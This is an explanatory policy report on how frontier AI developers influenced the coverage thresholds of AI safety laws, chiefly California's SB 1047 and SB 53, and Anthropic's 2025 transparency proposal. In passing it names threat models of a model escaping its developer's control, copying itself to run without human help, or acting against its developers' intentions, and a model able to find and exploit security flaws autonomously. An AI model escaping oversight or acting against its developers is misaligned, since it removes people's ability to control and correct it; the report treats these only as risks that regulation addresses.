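# Frontier AI Developers' Proposals for Who and What AI Safety Laws Should Cover

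## What a coverage threshold is and what a safety level is

A frontier AI safety law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophes, and usually to publish how they do so. These catastrophes include an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, a large automated cyberattack, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Each law needs a coverage threshold, which is the test that decides whether the law applies to a model or company. If legislators set the threshold too low, start-ups and universities have to do paperwork for models that pose little danger, and if they set it too high, the law doesn't cover the dangerous models. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies with the most at stake, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, proposed thresholds in letters to legislators, published frameworks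 and draft bills.

Since 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used its own system of "safety levels", which ties safeguards to what its models can do. Its competitors have built similar systems. A legislature could copy such levels into law and specify what a developer must do at each one. It could instead require every large developer to have levels of some kind and let each company decide their content, or it could ignore levels and sort developers by computing power and money. The cases from 2024 on all concern which course lawmakers took and how much the companies influenced it.

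### Training compute

The usual measure for coverage is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The figure is a total, not a number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

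Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute. One is its number of parameters, the adjustable numerical values that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The rule of thumb is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs* multiplies 6 by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

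President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and California's 2025 law SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, about 317 times the GPT-3 figure. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would reach it. That would take about ten thousand A100 chips a full year at top speed, and real training runs are much slower.

The case for using training compute as a proxy for danger rests on scaling laws. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be able to do more, including harmful things. Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. A company can calculate its compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. The firms that rent out computing capacity can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers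 without a special exemption. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker, less worrying model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. That is hard to do with direct tests of danger, which require a model to test.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. It is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They would still count only the main run, because developers repeat the later steps constantly and, in 2024, those steps usually used little compute.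 California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By April 2025, OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which makes any fixed compute threshold less reliable.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The group projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold could also miss dangerous models. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler conclude, rightly it seems, that compute should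 serve as a first filter to decide who deserves a closer look, and should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer owes.

### Four kinds of threshold

People in this debate use the word "threshold" for at least four different things. SB 53 includes each of them, so it is a useful example.

The coverage threshold comes first and determines which developers the rules apply to. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations of training compute, and its rules for frontier developers apply to a developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than that.

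The covered group may include a duty tier, a class of developers with more duties than the rest. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for the "large frontier developer", which must also pass a size test. This test applies to the company, not to any one model, and requires annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. According to the legislative tracking firm MultiState (2025), every developer above the compute line publishes a basic transparency report about its models, and the large ones also publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The $500 million figure determines only which covered developers have the heavier duties, although people often quote it as if it determined who falls under the law.

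METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, describes capability thresholds as levels of model ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The standard example is substantial help in making a biological weapon. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it has chosen, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), but the law sets no capability threshold itself.

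The last term is the harm threshold, the amount of death, injury or damage that makes a risk "catastrophic" under the law. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, sets this at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The threshold determines which dangers a covered company's plan must address, not which companies the law covers. The companies' own definitions have started much higher, with both Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 referring to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

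A harm threshold specifies how severe an event must be, but not how likely. SB 53, for example, gives no probability and refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use "risk threshold" only for a limit that specifies both severity and likelihood. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They judge that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on such a number. For now, they would use compute to identify models that need scrutiny and capability thresholds to decide when stronger safeguards are needed. Risk estimates would help set the capability thresholds.

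Whether a law joins two conditions with "and" or "or" can matter as much as the numbers in them. Suppose three invented companies face a law with two conditions, training compute above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Passes an "and" test | Passes an "or" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A young AI laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | No | Yes |
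| A bank with a modest model of its own | 5 × 10^25 | $10 billion | No | Yes |
| An established AI developer | 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |

Adding a condition with "and" shrinks the group a law covers, while adding one with "or" enlarges it. SB 53 uses "and" for its upper tier. The young laboratory has crossed the compute threshold, so it owes the basic duties but not the heavier ones, and the bank owes nothing. If SB 53 used "or" instead, the bank would owe all the duties simply because it is rich. SB 53 does use "or" to define harm, so serious injury to 51 people is enough without any property damage, and so is a $2 billion loss in which nobody is hurt.

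### How a safety-level scheme works

Anthropic (2023) set out the first scheme of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. The company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities and, if a model has one, to have a particular set of safeguards in place before going further.

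As first designed, ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018, and it required nothing. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of danger. Such a model might produce information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.

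A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50 percent success rate on a list of test tasks. It had not yet defined ASL-4 or higher levels, but promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

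Each level carried two sets of safeguards. Containment measures guarded against the danger of merely possessing the model, above all the theft of its weights, the parameters that let anyone who has them run the model. At ASL-3, security had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could get the weights, and even a state should not be able to get them without significant expense. Deployment measures governed use. At ASL-3 they included automated detection of misuse and intensive testing before release, in which experts tried to make the model do harm. On paper, Anthropic had to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards, and a pause could cost it money.

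The comparison with biosafety fails in one respect, as Anthropic admitted. Scientists can study the germs at the top biosafety levels, but the upper ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic described the exercise as "building the airplane while flying it". If legislators had copied the ASLs into a statute in 2023, the statute would also have had undefined upper levels.

Testing turned out to be harder than the design implied. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, including classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) judged the safeguards feasible but the levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was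 high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. When in doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. A company can choose to do that, but a regulator who had to prove in court that a model had crossed a capability threshold would be in a much worse position. This is probably the best practical argument for keeping capability out of the coverage threshold. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the ASLs describe only the safeguards on existing models.

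GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting these rules in August 2026. The existing version was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had become the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them,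 without a person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted its own version within months of Anthropic's. The main levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are called Critical Capability Levels. Each is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Google runs "early warning" tests and sets an alert below each level, so that staff can plan a response before a model reaches it. The 2026 version added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe risks.

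The developers' safety-level schemes are broadly similar, but they differ on points that a legislature would have to settle before writing safety levels into law. One is whether a developer may release a dangerous model because a competitor has already released one just as dangerous. Google may count this in favour of release, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out that argument for fear of a race to the bottom.

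## Anthropic's 2024 letter and California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers of the largest models to write a safety framework, called a safety and security protocol, to be able to shut their models down, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This harm threshold covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill is still useful evidence of how much a developer can influence legislation, because Anthropic put its requests in writing and Wiener amended the bill about three weeks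 later.

### The coverage rule before Anthropic wrote

The bill originally defined covered models partly by ability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less compute if one could reasonably expect them to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The developer of a covered model could avoid many of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.

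Legislators removed both tests before Anthropic sent its letter, so the bill no longer used capability to decide which developers had duties. By June a cost condition had replaced the benchmark test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the rule as more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The same committee removed the exemption for models that developers could show to be safe, by then called the "limited duty exemption". The committee also gave the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would create, the power to change the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. Neither the cost threshold nor the updating power came from Anthropic's letter.

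LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces the July 3 text that Anthropic criticised. That text covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Developers estimated the cost themselves, and salaries and data did not count towards it. The test measured the model, not the size of the company. A start-up that spent $120 million on a single sufficiently large training run would have had the full set of duties, while a giant company with only cheap models would have had none.

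The two conditions coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations, since 10^26 operations then cost exactly $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. With cheaper computing, the cost condition would therefore have excluded some models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data. Companies often fine-tune models that somebody else built. Under the July text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the dollar cost, had made a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. Fine-tuning with less computing produced a "covered model derivative". Plain copies and copies combined with other software also counted as derivatives. The original developer's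 protocol had to address the risks of derivatives. This mattered most to companies such as Meta, which lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models and would have kept some responsibility for versions that strangers had altered.

### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) refused to support SB 1047 as it stood but promised support if legislators made all of the changes it listed. It did not commit to a position if they made only some of them.

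Anthropic accepted much of Wiener's case. It told Wicks that companies do not have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core," under which developers of models costing more than $100 million would have a protocol, tell the public honestly how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. It objected mostly to how the bill would be enforced. The July text let the state seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one, even if nobody had been harmed. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A developer's protocol also had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the developer had to consider guidance that the Frontier Model Division had not yet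 written.

Anthropic's main argument was that the field was too young for a state office to prescribe precautions. The company's own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old. Although its leaders, including the chief executive, had worked on the draft for months, they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that if developers did not yet know which precautions worked, a new office that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong ones and lock the whole industry into them.

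Anthropic proposed deterrence instead, with companies writing their safety protocols as they saw fit. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen and a defect in the protocol had contributed to it, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. No court would blame the laptop's manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the attack, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

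Anthropic did not propose changing the main coverage threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, raise the threshold after public consultation. It did not ask for a power to lower the threshold, because the stated purpose was to narrow coverage as knowledge of the risks improved. It also wanted a fine-tuned model to count as a new model only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

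The $10 million figure in that formula would almost never have applied. A model covered because of its original training must have cost more than $100 million, so 10 percent of its cost is always more than $10 million. In practice, Anthropic was proposing a 10 percent threshold, which would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced his amendments on August 15, as the bill left Wicks's committee. The Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that he said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. The following comparison of Anthropic's requests with the final bill uses the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

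| Anthropic's request | Text of July 3 | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep coverage at 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same | No change |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | Frontier Model Division resets the compute figures from 2027 | The agency resets them, up or down; dollar lines stay fixed apart from inflation | Partly adopted |
| Fine-tuning test of $10 million or 10% of original cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Partly adopted |
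| Leave the content of protocols to companies | Long list of contents; "reasonable assurance" | Somewhat shorter list; "reasonable care" | Partly adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division under a board of five | No Division; agency answers to a board of nine | Adopted, but some powers survive |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to protocol failures, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Civil penalties without harm | Main penalties need harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not | Partly adopted |
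| Count the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | A consideration for draft jury instructions | A factor in the bill itself | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Filing with the Division | Redacted publication; attorney general can see the rest | Adopted in substance |
| Remove references to perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement of compliance | Adopted |
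| Remove uniform pricing for models and computing | Present | Absent | Adopted |
| Order secure storage of weights instead of deletion | Courts may order deletion | No mention of either | Partly adopted |
| Expect less exact and reproducible test plans | Replicable tests in the protocol before training | Replicable records of tests before release | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Unclear | Exception for reasonable evaluation | Adopted in substance |
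| Exclude US military and intelligence uses, and drop the catch-all category of critical harm | Neither | Exception for conflicts with federal contracts; catch-all remains | Mostly refused |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Present | Present | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Broad | Broad, with lighter duties for contractors | Mostly refused |
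| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

The main coverage threshold did not change. Coverage changed only for developers who fine-tune other people's models, and for them Wiener adopted the $10 million figure from Anthropic's formula but not the 10 percent figure. If a company had spent $40 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that had cost $1 billion, the final bill would have covered that company, but Anthropic's formula would not have.

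The new dollar test would have made little immediate difference. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the new $10 million threshold. The test would have mattered only once prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, or once the agency had lowered the compute figure. It was valuable because it was permanent. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin presents it as protection for the open-source community, because no agency could ever impose duties on someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

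The $10 million figure is also the clearest sign of Anthropic's influence on the bill's coverage, because it appears in the company's letter but not in the July text. This does not prove the influence, since Calvin credits conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups in general, and several people might suggest a round number like $10 million.

The final bill did not adopt Anthropic's proposal that the agency be able only to raise the threshold. It required the agency to revise both compute figures every year from 2027, in either direction, after considering how much computing had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out. Anthropic therefore lost little, because a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, and even a very low compute figure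 could not have brought in a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million.

Enforcement changed much more. The July text allowed civil penalties without harm, but let courts order a shutdown or the deletion of a model only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. The August amendments reversed this. A developer would pay the main civil penalty only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, though the harm did not have to be catastrophic. The bill no longer set a harm condition for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, but Calvin notes that California law already reserves them for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The final text does not require the attorney general to wait for an event before seeking an injunction, although the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported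 that it did.

Lawmakers also kept some control over the content of protocols. A developer still had to describe its testing procedure, how that procedure dealt with later changes to the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It had to consider the agency's guidance but did not have to follow it. Lawmakers lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" that the protocol would prevent an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care", which courts already use in negligence cases. A court would ask whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable person in its position would have been.

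On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the new bill. Anthropic (2024) called it "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It did not ask him to sign the bill. Anthropic was satisfied with the bill's coverage, writing that the thresholds would reach it and the other large laboratories and largely exempt smaller companies. "Halfway" is fair on average, although the final bill was close to the July text on coverage and much closer to what Anthropic had suggested on penalties.

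Anthropic still worried about two aspects of enforcement. The Government Operations Agency could now issue binding rules for the auditors who would check developers every year, and Anthropic feared that these rules might bring back prescriptive standards. It also thought the attorney general might overreach with injunctions. It expected the burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

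### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

Consumer Watchdog described Anthropic's recommended changes as loosening the bill's legal liability. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill for other reasons, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were more about "optics" than substance. He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. Some supporters of strong rules later complained that Anthropic had won a much softer bill and then declined to endorse it.

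These critics have a good case on penalties. Before the August amendments, a developer that ignored the law could expect a penalty of millions of dollars even if no harm had occurred. Afterwards, it could expect one only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked in writing for less pre-harm enforcement, and Wiener said he had listened. The same charge fails on coverage, because every company that would have counted as training a covered model from scratch under the July text would also have counted under the final one.

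Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could be penalized. Developers would have to publish redacted audit reports as well as their protocols. Anthropic had asked for publication of the protocols, but not for earlier audits or binding rules for auditors, and it was uneasy about the auditing rules.

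The final bill also made an important concession that Anthropic had not asked for in its letter. Anthropic would have let the state enforce the duty to write, publish and follow a protocol even if no harm had occurred. Under the final text, a developer that published no protocol, or misled the public about its protocol, risked an injunction but no civil penalty unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. These are the easiest violations for a regulator to prove, and proving them doesn't require knowing which safety measures work.

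Anthropic's argument that best practice was immature is a strong one against letting a state office set technical standards. Later events support it. Anthropic's own quick tests of biological knowledge became inconclusive once its models began to pass most of them, so a regulator that had written those tests into binding standards in 2024 would have had to rewrite the standards almost immediately.

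Anthropic's concern about prescriptive regulation is a weaker argument against the July text as a whole. That text let developers write their own protocols, defined reasonable assurance as less than practical certainty, and required developers only to consider official guidance. The Frontier Model Division might later have built the prescriptive regime that Anthropic feared, but the bill did not already contain it. The fear was reasonable, but lawmakers could have addressed it by limiting the Division's powers and keeping penalties for developers that broke their own protocols.

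Liability after a catastrophe also requires knowledge of best practice, which Anthropic considered missing, because a court may have to decide whether a developer's protocol fell short of it. The final bill dealt with this partly by letting courts compare a developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That leaves much of the standard to the industry, and a weak protocol would not stand out if the others were weak too. Because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, liability also deters least for the largest disasters, which are the reason for having such a law. Anthropic acknowledged in August that liability was one option among several, and mentioned regulation through insurance and through private regulators as others.

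Several of Anthropic's requests were unrelated to the argument that the science was immature. Anthropic wanted to remove the identity checks on cloud customers because they duplicated federal rules, and it wanted 15 days to report incidents because a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with them. It also wanted narrower whistleblower rules, partly to protect trade secrets. According to LAist, legislators had widened those rules only in June, soon after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter about their difficulties in raising concerns. Lawmakers conceded little or nothing on these three points. They conceded most where the immaturity argument applied, although they also dropped the pricing rule and the references to perjury, which were largely unrelated to it.

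Anthropic probably helped weaken the bill's enforcement, and its reasons justified only part of that change. In August 2024, the company also suggested that prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

### OpenAI, Meta, Google and Musk

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. In a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise national security questions and that Congress, not California, should regulate them. It wrote that federal agencies have the expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thinly. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. OpenAI did not discuss the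 coverage threshold or propose a different one.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI named the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but its complaint was that a state would be in charge of them. OpenAI's main disagreement with Anthropic was about Congress. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but it did not expect Congress to act before the risks arrived, and it thought they could arrive in one to three years.

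Meta's main objection did concern coverage, because it involved the rule on derivatives. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open-source models that start-ups rely on. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, explained in an open letter described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that a company has little or no control over a model once other people have downloaded it, yet the bill would hold the company partly responsible for what they made of it.

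The August amendments addressed some of these objections. They limited the original developer's responsibility to harms that its own model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin read this to mean that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model without its help. Meta declined to comment on the changes. A week before they appeared, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was hard to fix by editing. Sherman had also complained that the bill relied on standards that do not exist. Meta was thus opposing the bill with an argument close to the one about immature practice that Anthropic used to ask for a different bill.

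Google also raised concerns with legislators. NetChoice, a trade association that counts Google and Meta among its members, joined other groups in asking Newsom to veto the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argues that companies could not be sure which models the bill would reach, because the Government Operations Agency could revise the definition of a covered model with only vague guidance. This objection was reasonable for the compute figures but overstated for small developers, whom the fixed dollar thresholds would have protected whatever the agency did. A trade association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks about a particular clause.

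Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote on X on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill, and he compared AI with other products that can endanger the public. He did not comment on the bill's thresholds, which were relevant to xAI because its Grok-3 model would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations six months later.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected OpenAI's view that the state should leave the matter to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

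Newsom objected to the bill's coverage threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the central question as whether to regulate models by their cost and the number of computations behind them, or by the risks they actually pose. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would apply strict standards to even the most basic tasks if a large model performed them.

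Answering the first complaint would mean extending the bill to small models that could be as dangerous as large ones, while answering the second would mean loosening its rules for large models that do harmless work. A legislature could try to do both by testing each model's abilities, but nobody had reliable tests, which was the problem Anthropic had described. Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" but offered no threshold of his own.

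His first complaint is valid but limited. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous at far below 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. The March version might not have covered it either, because such a model need not do well on common benchmarks. But a law that covers only some dangerous models can still be worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for complete protection. The dollar condition also kept universities and small companies out, which a test based only on risk would not have done.

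The bill used cost and computation only to decide which developers had to assess whether their models could cause critical harm and choose safeguards accordingly, a distinction Newsom's second complaint overlooks. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar use of compute as a first filter. Newsom was right, however, that the bill had no exemption for harmless models. A developer whose tests found no danger still had to maintain its protocol, audits and annual statements, because the Assembly had deleted the exemption for safe models in June. Restoring it would have met part of his objection without changing the threshold.

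In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom then convened a working group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

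## Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal

In early 2025, no American law required an AI company to have a safety framework. When the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its draft report in March, Anthropic pointed out that companies did not need a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and that some had none. Meanwhile, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a little-known provision of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on July 1. Six days later, Anthropic published a proposal for federal, state or international use, which did not ask Congress to override state laws. By December, Anthropic was describing the proposal as a framework for federal legislation.

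### Which companies it would cover

Anthropic set out the proposal in a blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and a two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Both limit the rules to the largest developers of frontier models, which a legislature would identify by a combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and research spending. Neither gives a compute figure, names an evaluation or explains how to combine the five measures.

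In its blog post, Anthropic wrote that the example thresholds it had discussed internally were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It offered these figures for discussion, not as demands, and invited start-ups to suggest where the thresholds should be. It also wanted legislators to review the thresholds periodically. The outline, which is closer to something a legislator could copy, contains no dollar figures. Axios's report on the day of the proposal mentioned only the $100 million.

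Of the five measures, only evaluation performance concerns what a model can do. Anthropic did not specify whether it meant tests of dangerous abilities or general benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers one possible definition based on general benchmarks. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of them. Under such a rule, a developer could stop being covered simply because its competitors had improved.

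Covering developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold matters most for well-funded laboratories with no products. For example, a laboratory might spend $1.5 billion a year on research, have no revenue, and train models that meet whatever compute and evaluation tests the legislature has chosen. The law would cover it because of its research budget. Under a revenue test alone, it would be exempt until it launched a product, however dangerous its models were.

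The wording of Anthropic's blog post does not make clear whether it intended one test with two ways to pass or two alternative tests from which a legislature would pick one. The outline is also ambiguous, because it would exempt small firms using "either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold". If a company could qualify for the exemption by falling below either threshold, the law would cover only companies above both, and the laboratory with no sales would be exempt. The ambiguity lasted until June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) proposed a rule under which either revenue or research spending would be enough, alongside a compute test.

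Even the broadest reading has a gap, because it counts a company's annual spending but not its cash reserves. A laboratory with no sales and an annual budget of $600 million would fall below both example figures. SB 1047 would have covered that laboratory if it spent $150 million of its budget on computing for a single training run of more than 10^26 operations.

### What covered developers would owe

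A covered company would have to write and follow a "Secure Development Framework", the proposal's term for a safety framework, explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models that act on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. It set no harm threshold in deaths or dollars. The definition left out cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, although Anthropic's 2024 letter had given cyberattacks as an example of catastrophic misuse. This omission looks serious because OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity in 2026.

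The framework would have to identify the models it applied to and describe the company's standards, capability tests and safeguards. It would also have to explain how the company could amend it, name a corporate officer responsible for it, and describe how employees could raise concerns without retaliation. Before releasing a model, the company would separately confirm that it had put the framework into practice. The company would keep copies of every version of the framework for at least five years.

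The company would publish the framework on its website and certify that it was complying. When it released a new model, or added a substantial new capability to an existing one, it would publish a system card summarising how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards the framework required. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as it briefly justified each redaction. Because system cards are required only at release, a company that never released its models would not have to publish one.

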